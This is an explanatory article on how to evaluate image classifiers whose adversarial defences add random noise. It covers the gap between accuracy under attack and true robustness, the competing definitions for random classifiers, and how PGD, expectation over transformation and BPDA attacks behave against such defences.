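# Does accuracy under attack show robustness when a defence adds noise?

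## What does accuracy under attack measure?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered within an allowed limit, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers found this effect in deep neural networks in 2013 and have since proposed hundreds of defences. Some add noise by randomly transforming the picture before classifying it, or by making the network itself random.

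Evaluators usually test a defence by running an attack on each picture in a test set and measuring the share that the classifier still labels correctly. Papers report this share as the accuracy under attack, and defences that add noise often do well on it. We can't tell from a high score alone whether few adversarial examples exist or whether plenty exist and the noise kept the attack from finding them.

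### What the attacker may do

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change, computed rather than random, could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. Pictures computed against one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that much simpler linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause. The definition has hardly changed since 2013. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with two pictures of a panda that look identical, only one of which the network labels correctly.

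In symbols, let *f* be the classifier, *x* a picture and *y* its correct label. An altered picture *x′* is an adversarial example for *x* if

$$D(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y,$$

where *D* measures the distance between two pictures and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A common choice for *D* is the ℓ∞ distance, which is simply the largest change to any single pixel value. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, use the budgets of a standard benchmark: 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection in a thousand classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so on CIFAR-10 the attacker may shift each one by at most eight levels.

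Accuracy under attack is only meaningful if a budget limits how much the attacker can change the image. An attacker who can change the value of every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label.

The budget is one part of the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without it nobody could say what would count as a refutation. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or a specific one. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence, while a black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the output. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples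 against a substitute model and hopes that they work on the real one.

Fenaux and colleagues call white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, whose owners guard the weights. That is a fair point about practice, but evaluators assume a white-box attacker because a model that withstands somebody who knows everything also withstands somebody who knows less, and the reverse does not hold. For a random defence, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that even a white-box attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw that the defence will use at test time.

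### How the standard attack searches

The loss function *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) of a neural network with weights θ increases as the network's confidence in the correct label *y* for a picture *x* falls. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase it.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written ∇ₓ*L*, gives the direction of that push: for every pixel it shows whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies this over and over. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

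$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current picture *xᵗ* and keeps only its sign, +1 or −1 for each pixel value. The attacker then moves every value by the step size α in that direction and applies the projection Π, which brings any value more than ε from the original back to that limit (*S* is the set of allowed changes). With ε = 8 and α = 2, a value takes four steps in the same direction to go from its original level to the limit. The search begins at a random point within the limit, and the attacker can restart it from other random points and keep the best result.

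PGD is a local search that follows the gradient from its current point, and how much it finds depends on how long it runs. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it against attacks with the same perturbation budget. The network classified 95.6% of the digits correctly against a single gradient step. Accuracy fell to 93.2% against forty steps of PGD and 89.3% against a hundred steps with twenty restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 56.1% against a single step to 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

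Each comparison used the same weights, test pictures and budget throughout, so the networks' robustness cannot have changed. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on both the model and the attack, and a figure quoted for the model alone is incomplete.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust on that picture, since anyone can feed it the altered copy, which is within the budget, and see the wrong label. A failed attack leaves two possibilities: either no adversarial example exists within the budget, or one exists and the attack missed it. Such a miss is called a search failure.

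*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how badly an attack's search can fail. One defence had a reported accuracy under attack of 60.15%, but its code let some of the network's internal statistics drift while the attack was running, so the model's behaviour changed during the search. With those statistics frozen and 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, accuracy fell to 1% or less, which means that nearly all the pictures that had survived the original attack were already vulnerable.

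Robust accuracy is the quantity everyone would like to have: the share of test pictures for which no allowed change causes an error. Computing it means ruling out every possible change to every picture, which is out of reach for most networks. What an evaluator can do is close in on it from both sides. An attack gives a ceiling, since a picture that no change can break will survive any attack. A proof that no allowed change alters a correct answer gives a floor, and the share of pictures with such a proof is the certified accuracy. For a deterministic model, on one set of pictures and one threat model,

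certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The first inequality can be strict because a method of proof may fail on a picture that is safe. Upper and lower bounds can also be found for a single picture. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) bounds the worst-case margin by which the correct label beats a rival label. A 200-step PGD attack gives the upper bound, and a verifier, which is a program that looks for proofs, gives the lower bound.

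### Splitting the score in two

Call robust accuracy *R*. The remaining share of the pictures, 1 − *R*, is vulnerable, and that includes any picture the model gets wrong without an attack, since "no change" is an allowed change. Let *q* be the share of vulnerable pictures on which the attack finds an error. The pictures still correct after the attack are then of two kinds. All the robust ones survive, a share *R* of the total. Of the vulnerable ones, the attack misses a share 1 − *q*, and these survive as well. Adding them up gives the accuracy under attack, *A*:

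$$A = R + (1 - R)(1 - q).$$

In an invented example, an undefended model has *R* = 40%, and the attack finds 98% of its vulnerable pictures, so *A* = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 41.2%. A noisy model has *R* = 38%, but the attack finds only 70% of its vulnerable pictures, so *A* = 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.30 = 56.6%. (What *R* means for a random classifier needs some care, but here it is just a plain number.) The noisy model's reported score, *A*, is about 15 points higher, even though its *R* is 2 points lower.

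A reader also can't work out *R* from the 56.6%, because the formula has two unknowns and the paper reports only one number. The 56.6% is consistent with a model with *R* = 56.6% facing a perfect attack, with the model just described, and with a model with no robustness (*R* = 0) facing an attack that finds 43.4% of the adversarial examples that exist.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, obscurity is *A* − *R*, which equals (1 − *R*)(1 − *q*). It is 1.2 points for the undefended model above and 18.6 for the noisy one.

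Real defences can do worse than the invented one. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that randomly resizes and pads each ImageNet picture. Accuracy was 36% under the kind of attack used in the defence's original evaluation, which targeted 21 fixed versions of the transformation. An attack on the random model itself reduced accuracy to about 1%. If *R* was no higher than that, the original attack had a *q* of about 64%, and about 35 of the 36 points came from search failure.

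For a few small networks, we don't have to infer *q*. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) turned the question "does an adversarial example exist?" into an optimisation problem that a solver can answer exactly. For some MNIST networks, they answered it for every test picture. The table shows four of these networks, alike in architecture and each trained to resist its own budget. The accuracies are 100% minus the published error rates, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

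| Budget ε (pixels from 0 to 1) | Certified by an earlier method | Robust accuracy *R* | Accuracy under PGD *A* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% | 80% |

These networks are deterministic and add no noise, yet at the largest budget PGD failed to find an adversarial example for one in five vulnerable pictures, which overstated robust accuracy by almost 10 points. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget.

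Even the 80% overstates how well the attack searches. At that budget, the network misclassifies 26.13% of the digits without any attack, and these count as found although no search was needed. If PGD got credit for all of them, excluding them lowers *q* to 57%.

How pictures are counted also affects the attack success rate, which many papers report in place of accuracy. Counted over all test pictures, it is 1 − *A*, or *q*(1 − *R*). But Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether a picture must be classified correctly before the attack to count. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is right on 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 45.8% of attacked ones. Its attack success rate is 54.2% over all pictures, and 47.5% over those it first got right, if none of the initial mistakes turned into correct answers. These rates differ by almost 7 points for the same model and attack,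 so success rates from two papers are comparable only if both count the same way.

### How a defence can lower *q* without raising *R*

A gradient-based attack fails when the model gives it no useful gradients. If adversarial examples still exist, this is called gradient masking, and it is easy to cause. For example, suppose a network is changed to output 1 for the winning label and 0 for the rest, instead of graded confidence scores. The output then no longer responds to small changes in the picture, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But every picture gets the same label as before, so *R* is unchanged.

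Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of masking that result from a defence's design. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation that has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Compressing the picture as a JPEG before classification shatters gradients because the compression rounds values off. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a network many times, using each output as the next input. This loop amounts to an extremely deep network, and a gradient passed back through it can shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

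Noise causes stochastic gradients. When the network or the transformation of its input is random, each gradient computation uses a new draw of the noise. PGD therefore bases each step on the model under one draw, but the final image is classified under another. The attacker can counter this by averaging gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation, but an evaluation that runs unmodified PGD does not do this.

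All masking lowers *q* without removing adversarial examples, and Carlini and colleagues warn against taking the failure of a gradient attack as a sign that there are fewer of them. But a low *q* does not rule out a change in *R*, because noise might hinder the search and also make some pictures truly harder to break. Since both effects lower the attack success rate, a lower rate with the noise defence than without it does not show whether *R* rose, *q* fell, or both.

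## What does robustness mean when the classifier is random?

Splitting a score into *R* and *q* presumes that every picture is either robust or vulnerable. Random classifiers don't fit that scheme, because they may label the same altered picture correctly at one attempt and wrongly at the next. The most anyone can give for such a picture is a probability. Let *r* stand for one draw of the noise, and let *c*(*x′*, *r*) be 1 if the classifier labels the picture *x′* correctly under that draw and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a correct label is then the average over draws,

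$$p(x') = \mathbb{E}_r\big[c(x', r)\big].$$

Researchers can choose how low *p*(*x′*) must fall before *x′* counts as an adversarial example. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, count any change to the input that lowers the probability at all, so a drop from 100% to 99% is enough. Papers on random defences use the term "robust accuracy" for at least four different quantities.

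### Four quantities under one name

In the simplest case, the attacker commits to one altered picture, the defence then draws its noise, and the classifier answers once. Noise drawn in this order is hidden noise: the attacker knows its distribution but not the draw. The attacker's best choice is the allowed picture with the lowest *p*, so the score for one test picture is

$$\min_{x'} p(x'),$$

where *x′* ranges over all pictures within the budget. The average of this over the test set is the expected accuracy on one fresh draw. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, use the same quantity subtracted from 1, as a risk. Their attacker knows the whole classifier and can query it without limit, but can neither see nor influence the draw.

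A defence can also run the classifier on many draws and return the most common label. With an unlimited number of draws, this majority vote is no longer random. If there are only two labels, the vote is right whenever *p*(*x′*) exceeds one half, so it raises a picture's worst case of 60% to 100% and lowers one of 40% to 0%. With a finite number of draws, the vote is still slightly random. Randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture, originally used 100 copies. A vote of that size with *p* = 60% is right about 97% of the time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes the remaining randomness by drawing the noise in advance and using the same draws for every input.

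The third quantity applies to an attacker who can try more than once. If the defence draws new noise for each submission, the chance that it labels *x′* correctly *N* times in a row is *p*(*x′*)ᴺ. When *p*(*x′*) is 90%, the defence labels ten submissions in a row correctly only 35% of the time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measures robustness this way for attackers who need only one success.

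The fourth is accuracy against fixed noise. Here the defence draws its noise once, the attacker learns the draw and searches against it, and the defence uses the same draw again at test time. For one test picture the score, averaged over the draws that the defence might have made, is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_{x'} c(x', r)\Big].$$

Fixing the noise does not by itself lower average accuracy. Lucas and colleagues point out that a classifier that keeps one randomly chosen noise draw has the same average accuracy on a given picture as one that draws new noise each time. Accuracy falls because the attacker can now search for a picture tailored to that draw.

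An older definition, given by Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, measures stability. They call a random classifier robust if, for most pictures, no allowed change shifts the distribution of its output by more than a set amount. They note that the result depends on how one measures the shift. Under the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of labels, a limit of 0.1 means that *p* can drop by at most ten percentage points. But a stable classifier may still be inaccurate. For example, one that guesses at random among ten labels is perfectly stable and right 10% of the time.

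### Why fixed noise gives the lower number

The expected accuracy on one draw and the accuracy against fixed noise contain the same two operations, an average over the noise and a minimum over the attacker's choices, in opposite orders. The order matters:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_{z} c(z, r)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{x'} \mathbb{E}_r\big[c(x', r)\big] = \min_{x'} p(x').$$

The inequality holds because, for any picture *x′* and any draw *r*, the minimum over *z* is at most *c*(*x′*, *r*). Averaging over *r* shows that the left-hand side of the inequality is at most *p*(*x′*) for every *x′*, including the one with the lowest *p*. The left-hand side can be lower because an attacker who knows the draw can prepare a different picture for each one, instead of having to choose a single picture for all draws.

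Single-draw accuracy against fixed noise is therefore a lower bound on single-draw accuracy against hidden noise. Without an attacker, there is no minimum to take, so the two accuracies are equal. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) defines the ordinary risk of a randomised classifier as the average of the risks of the classifiers it chooses from.

The bound holds between the true minimum accuracies, which an evaluator rarely knows. Someone who measures 40% accuracy with fixed noise can't conclude that accuracy with hidden noise is at least 40%, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples.

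Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also calculate the size of the gap. For each picture, they take the share of draws that an attacker could defeat if he knew which draw he faced, and subtract the largest share that a single altered picture can defeat. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player does best to keep the choice of heads or tails unpredictable. Its average over the test distribution is exactly the hidden-noise accuracy minus the fixed-noise accuracy. If one altered picture defeats every draw that can be defeated, the gap is zero and hiding the noise does not help the defender.

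### Two classifiers and a coin

Suppose a defence tosses a fair coin to decide which of two classifiers, *f*₁ or *f*₂, labels a picture. Both label the original correctly, but *f*₁ mislabels it if the attacker raises one particular pixel by at least five levels, and *f*₂ does if the attacker raises a different pixel by at least five. The budget this time limits the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 6. Raising either pixel by five uses 5 of that. Raising both uses √(25 + 25) ≈ 7.1, which exceeds the budget, so the two adversarial regions, the sets of allowed changes that fool each classifier, do not overlap.

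An attacker who knows the result of the coin toss can raise the matching pixel and fool the classifier every time, so accuracy against fixed noise is 0%. An attacker who must submit the picture before the toss can fool only one of the two classifiers, and the coin selects the other one half the time. Accuracy against hidden noise is therefore 50%, however much computing the attacker uses. Both classifiers are vulnerable, but any one picture fools only half of the draws, so the matching penny gap is 100% − 50% = 50%.

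Adding a third classifier, with a third pixel of its own, spreads the four quantities further apart.

| Score on this picture | Two classifiers | Three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy on one fresh draw | 50% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote of all the classifiers | tie | 100% |
| Chance of surviving 10 submissions | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy against fixed, known noise | 0% | 0% |

The three-classifier defence could truthfully claim anything from 0% to 100%, depending on which row its designers meant. The vote scores 100% because the attacker can fool only one of the three classifiers. The fixed-noise figure is not always a lower bound for the other rows. If *f*₂ had no adversarial examples, the pair would score 50% against fixed noise but survive ten submissions only 0.1% of the time.

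Even the 50% figure assumes that the attacker finds the best change to the image, and the usual attack may not find it. PGD on the average loss of *f*₁ and *f*₂ starts by raising both pixels, since each contributes to the average. If it splits the budget evenly, each pixel rises by about 4.2 levels, which fools neither classifier, and the evaluator records 100% accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag describe a two-classifier case of this kind and prove that, for random ensembles of linear classifiers, PGD on the averaged loss may find no adversarial change even when one exists within the budget. If the coin-tossing defence scored 100% for this reason, 50 of those percentage points would come from the coin toss and the rest from the failed search.

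### Does the 50% count as robustness?

Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the noise. Under that assumption, suppose a defence picks between two classifiers with equal probability, and each has adversarial examples but no input fools both. An attacker who knows all of these examples still fails half the time. A defence can therefore score well under attack even when every draw of the noise has adversarial examples and the attacker can find them, as long as no single example works on all draws.

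This robustness lasts only while the defender can keep the draw secret and limit the number of attempts. If the defence reuses one random seed and the seed leaks, accuracy under attack falls to 0%. If it tosses the coin again for every submission, accuracy falls to 0.1% after ten attempts. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) contrasts login systems, which can lock a user out after a few failures, with spam and phishing filters, where an attacker can resubmit as often as he likes. An accuracy of 50% on one draw may be of some use in a login system, but it is almost useless in a spam filter with the same classifiers, coin and budget.

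The coin's 50% comes from hiding the noise and allowing the attacker one attempt. It makes little sense to argue about whether that figure is "real", but a paper that reports it should state both conditions.

### Chance errors counted as attacks

The evaluations discussed so far overstate the defence's robustness, but an evaluation of a random defence can also understate it. Suppose that a classifier labels a picture correctly 95% of the time whatever the attacker does to it within the budget. An evaluator runs PGD for 100 steps, checks the label after each step with new noise, and counts the attack as successful if any check fails. The chance of passing all 100 checks is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the evaluator will count the attack as successful with probability 99.4%.

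The evaluator would report that accuracy had fallen from 95% to 0.6%, even though the attack did nothing. Checking the unaltered picture 100 times would give the same result. If the evaluator took the picture that failed and classified it again with fresh noise, the label would still be correct 95% of the time.

Counting this way is established practice in some work on diffusion purification. This defence adds noise to a picture, then removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures) before classification. Kassis and colleagues compare the scoring rules in use. Most earlier studies purify the final altered picture once and record whether the label is right. A newer rule, "worst-case robustness", purifies the picture *N* times at each attack step, typically with *N* = 10, and counts a single misclassification as a success for the attack. Over 100 steps,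 the attack gets 1,000 chances, so a picture that is classified correctly with probability *p* = 99.9% each time has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

The newer rule has a rationale, since it models an attacker who resubmits. But its result covers many attempts, so readers can't compare it with a figure for one attempt on the same defence.

In an appendix to *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report a small experiment that shows how much the results of two rules can differ on a single run. They attacked a diffusion purifier, using 64 ImageNet pictures that the defence had classified correctly. They ran PGD for 100 iterations at a budget of 8/255, with gradients averaged over the noise. To keep the computation manageable, they attacked a weaker version of the defence with only nine diffusion steps, which let them compute gradients through all of it. After every iteration,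 they passed the current pictures through the complete defence and classifier and recorded the labels.

At the end, 9 of the 64 pictures (14.1%) had not been misclassified at any iteration. The share classified correctly at a given iteration was about twice as high, averaging 28.1% over iterations 50 to 100. Räber and colleagues report both numbers and offer the 14.1% as an estimate of worst-case robustness.

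By itself, the 14.1% is weak evidence that the attack worked. With no attacker present, a defence that labelled each picture correctly 98.1% of the time would also leave about 14.1% of the pictures without an error after 100 checks. The 28.1% is much better evidence, because chance errors at that rate could not lower the average accuracy at a single iteration from 100% to 28%. It is also the closer estimate for an attacker with one submission, while the 14.1% applies to an attacker who submits all 100 intermediate pictures and needs only one to be misclassified.

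Neither figure is precise. With 64 pictures, a 95% confidence interval around 14.1% runs from roughly 8% to 25%. The paper also gives the lowest accuracy at any iteration, which is 21.9%, or 14 pictures. Because the readings fluctuate with the noise, the lowest one is probably low partly by chance, so the average is safer to quote.

The experimenters selected all 64 pictures because the defence classified them correctly before the attack, but a picture classified correctly on one draw may be misclassified on the next without any attack. Räber and colleagues acknowledge that such errors make attack success rates hard to compare with those of other defences. They allow for the selection by multiplying 28.1% by the defence's accuracy on unaltered pictures, 70.7%, which gives 19.9%. The same correction would turn 14.1% into about 10%. It counts every picture outside the selected group as an error,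 which is slightly harsh on a random defence, which would classify some of those pictures correctly on another draw.

### Scoring the final picture on fresh noise

The remedy is to score the attacker's picture on random draws that were not used to choose it. The attacker may use as many other draws as they like to search for a good picture, but must commit to one before the evaluator scores it.

The chosen picture still needs to be retested on fresh draws even if the attacker uses more draws during the search. Suppose an attacker compares 100 candidate pictures by classifying each one 20 times, and all of them have a true *p* of 95%. There is about an 80% chance that the classifier will get at least one candidate right in 16 or fewer of its 20 trials, an apparent accuracy of 80% or less. The attacker would choose the candidate with the lowest apparent accuracy, but on fresh draws the classifier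 would still get it right about 95% of the time.

How many fresh draws to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Kassis and colleagues call scoring on a single purification statistically invalid, because one draw can't show how likely a given picture is to fail. Their objection is right for a single picture but too strong for the average over a test set, where one fresh draw per picture gives an unbiased estimate of the expected accuracy. The draws alone contribute a standard error of up to 6 percentage points to that estimate with 64 pictures, and up to 1.6 points with a thousand.

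However, average accuracy does not show how the failures are distributed. One defence may label every attacked picture correctly half the time, while another always labels the same half of the pictures correctly and the rest incorrectly. Both score 50% on one fresh draw of the noise. After ten submissions of each picture, the first defence has labelled only 0.1% of them correctly every time, and the second 50%. An evaluator can predict this difference only by scoring each final picture on many fresh draws.

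## How does added noise make a gradient attack fail?

When PGD attacks a noisy classifier, it computes each gradient from a single draw of the noise. This matters more when the gradient varies a lot between draws relative to the part that stays the same.

### One step on a noisy model

Under one draw of the defence's noise, the gradient for a single pixel value is μ plus an error with standard deviation *s*, where μ is the average gradient over all draws. The sign of μ shows which way to move the value to raise the average loss. PGD uses only the sign of the computed gradient, so the attacker moves the value the wrong way whenever the error flips that sign. If the error is normally distributed, one draw gives the right sign with probability Φ(|μ|/*s*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

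The attacker can also compute the gradient under *m* independent draws and average the results. Averaging leaves μ alone and shrinks the standard deviation to *s*/√*m*, so the probability of the right sign becomes

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{m}\,\frac{|\mu|}{s}\right).$$

Suppose that the noise is ten times as large as the signal, so |μ|/*s* = 0.1.

| Draws averaged (*m*) | Chance of the right sign | Expected progress, compared with a step that has every sign right |
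|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 25 | 69% | 38% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

The last column follows from the middle one. Over a short step, moving a value the right way raises the average loss by the step size times |μ|, and moving it the wrong way lowers the loss by the same amount. When 54% of moves are right and 46% are wrong, the gains and losses nearly cancel. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and if they all had this ratio, a single-draw step would move about 1,660 the right way and 1,410 the wrong way.

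Every value still moves by the full step size, so the picture changes as much as in an ordinary attack, but the loss hardly rises. An evaluator who runs ten such steps will probably record high accuracy under attack because *q* is low.

A defence can add a lot of noise without having this effect. If |μ|/*s* is 2, one draw gives the right sign 98% of the time and plain PGD works almost as usual. Halving the ratio quadruples the number of draws needed, so at 0.05 the attacker needs 400 draws to get the right sign 84% of the time, compared with 100 draws at 0.1 in the table.

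### Averaging over the noise

Expectation over transformation (EOT) builds this averaging into PGD. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw *m* independent samples of the defence's noise, *r*₁ to *r*ₘ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture under each of them.
3. Average the *m* gradients.
4. Move every pixel value by the step size in the direction of the average's sign, and apply the projection.

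Write *L*(*x*, *r*) for the loss on picture *x* under draw *r*. The attacker wants to raise the average of *L* over the noise, and Athalye and colleagues justify the procedure with the identity

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(x, r)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(x, r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(x, r_j).$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and an expectation is a weighted sum. The average of many single-draw gradients therefore approaches the gradient of the average loss, if the loss has no jumps and the noise distribution does not depend on the picture.

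An attack with *k* steps and *m* draws per step needs *k* × *m* gradients. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) measures an attack's strength by this product. A graphics card with enough memory can process the *m* draws at once, so the extra draws add little time. Without that memory, the running time grows with the product. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that going from one draw to five made its transfer attacks much more successful, while going to ten helped little more and took far longer because memory ran short. For diffusion purification, even one gradient takes a lot of computation, which limits both *k* and *m*.

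Papers disagree about how many draws are enough, as we should expect if the ratio |μ|/*s* differs between defences. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten draws because more brought no significant gain. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), EOT was no stronger than plain PGD, and the paper concludes that single-draw gradients were already reliable. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a random defence for which neither five nor ten draws were enough. The defence's accuracy under attack fell by about 6 percentage points between five and twenty draws at a budget of 1/255, and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6.3 points of that fall came between ten and twenty draws, so an evaluation that stopped at ten would have overstated the defence's robustness by at least that much.

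If accuracy under attack stays the same when the number of draws doubles, that is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. In the example above, going from ten draws to twenty raises the share of correct signs from 62% to 67%, which may not change the accuracy noticeably. A hundred draws would raise the share to 84%.

### What to average

EOT usually averages the losses over the draws, but an attacker can instead average the network's outputs over the draws and compute one loss from that average. The outputs can be logits, which are the raw scores a network gives each label, or the probabilities it computes from those scores.

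How much each noise draw influences the attack depends on what the attacker averages. In a case with two labels, the network might give the correct label a probability of 99% under one draw and 1% under another. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to 1 minus the probability. If the attacker averages the gradients of this loss, the first draw gets a weight of 0.01 and the second a weight of 0.99, so the attack works mostly on the draw that already produces a wrong label and neglects the one it still has to defeat. Averaging the probabilities first gives the two draws equal weights, but both are close to zero because a probability near 0% or 100% hardly changes when the logits do. If the attacker instead averages the logits and raises the wrong label's logit relative to the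 correct one's, the draws get equal weights that are not close to zero.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) compared these choices on a defence that applies random sequences of image transformations. The tests used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. Averaging the cross-entropy losses gave the weakest of the four attacks tested. Averaging the probabilities did better, and averaging the logits did best, whether the attack then used cross-entropy or the gap between logits as its loss. The stronger attacks' gradients also varied less from draw to draw.

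The defence chooses a label by averaging probabilities over its draws, but the best attack used a different rule. An evaluator may therefore need to try several losses, even when the defence's code makes one look like the obvious choice.

### When a step has no derivative

Averaging gradients over many draws of the noise does not help if the gradient is zero under every draw. For example, a defence might add uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to each pixel value and then round to a whole level. An input of 100.3 becomes 100 on 70% of draws and 101 on 30%, so the average output is 100.3. Raising the input slightly raises the average output by the same amount, so the derivative of the average is 1. But under any one draw, a small enough change does not affect the rounded value, so the derivative is 0, and averaging over draws still gives 0. EOT relies on the average of the derivatives being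 equal to the derivative of the average, which is not true here because rounding makes the output jump.

Athalye and colleagues handle such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the picture through the defence and the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the same operations and multiplies their derivatives. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces the operation that lacks a usable derivative with a similar one that has one. Many defences output a picture that looks much like the input, so the substitute can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. This substitute is exactly right in the rounding example.

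Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes made the attack many times weaker or useless, because the attacker was then optimising against the substitute instead of the actual defence. Even when the forward pass uses the actual defence, each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps.

A poor substitute for a missing derivative can weaken an attack more than the missing derivative itself. The designers of BaRT, a defence that draws from a large pool of random image transformations, trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used these networks in the backward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and attacked it using EOT with different substitutes. Accuracy under attack was 52.3% with the imitation networks, 36.5% with the identity function, and 25.2% with exact derivatives where they existed and imitation networks elsewhere.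 One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on inputs fewer than 11 pixels away, whereas cropping a 224-pixel-wide image can move its contents much further.

BPDA and EOT deal with separate problems, so an attack on a defence that is both random and non-differentiable needs both. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that drops pixels at random and rebuilds the picture from the rest. When its designers attacked it, they replaced both operations with the identity function in the backward pass and did not average over the noise. The paper recommends averaging over the noise and approximating only the rebuilding, because dropping pixels is differentiable.

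*Stochastic Security* (2020) describes how to combine the two methods. The attacker runs several copies of the picture through the random processing, averages the network's outputs and computes the loss. The attacker then takes the gradient with respect to each processed copy and applies the average gradient to the original picture. The combination also works outside image classification. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), Olivier and Raj attacked a speech recogniser that adds noise to a recording and then cleans it with a non-differentiable filter. They used the identity function for the filter and averaged 16 gradients per step.

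### Why many small steps can replace averaging

Errors in the sign also average out over an attack. If the attacker takes 1,000 steps with one draw each, the earlier pixel value with |μ|/*s* = 0.1 moves the right way about 540 times and the wrong way about 460 times, a net drift of about 80 step lengths. The random spread is about √1000, or 32 step lengths. The drift is 2.5 times the spread, so the value ends up on the right side of its starting point about 99% of the time.

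This works only if the steps are small compared with the budget. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 0.1, a drift of 80 steps is just enough to carry the value from its original level to the limit. With steps of 2 levels, four steps in one direction reach the limit, and the projection discards any further progress. The value then wanders across the allowed range. In the long run it is on the right side of its original level only about 62% of the time, and running more steps does not improve that.

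If EOT uses the same 1,000 gradients for ten steps of 100 draws each, the drift is 6.8 steps and the spread is 2.3. The ratio of drift to spread is then 3.0, compared with 2.5 for the single-draw attack, so averaging has a modest advantage. This is because the single-draw attack takes the sign of each gradient and discards its size, whereas EOT averages the gradients before taking the sign.

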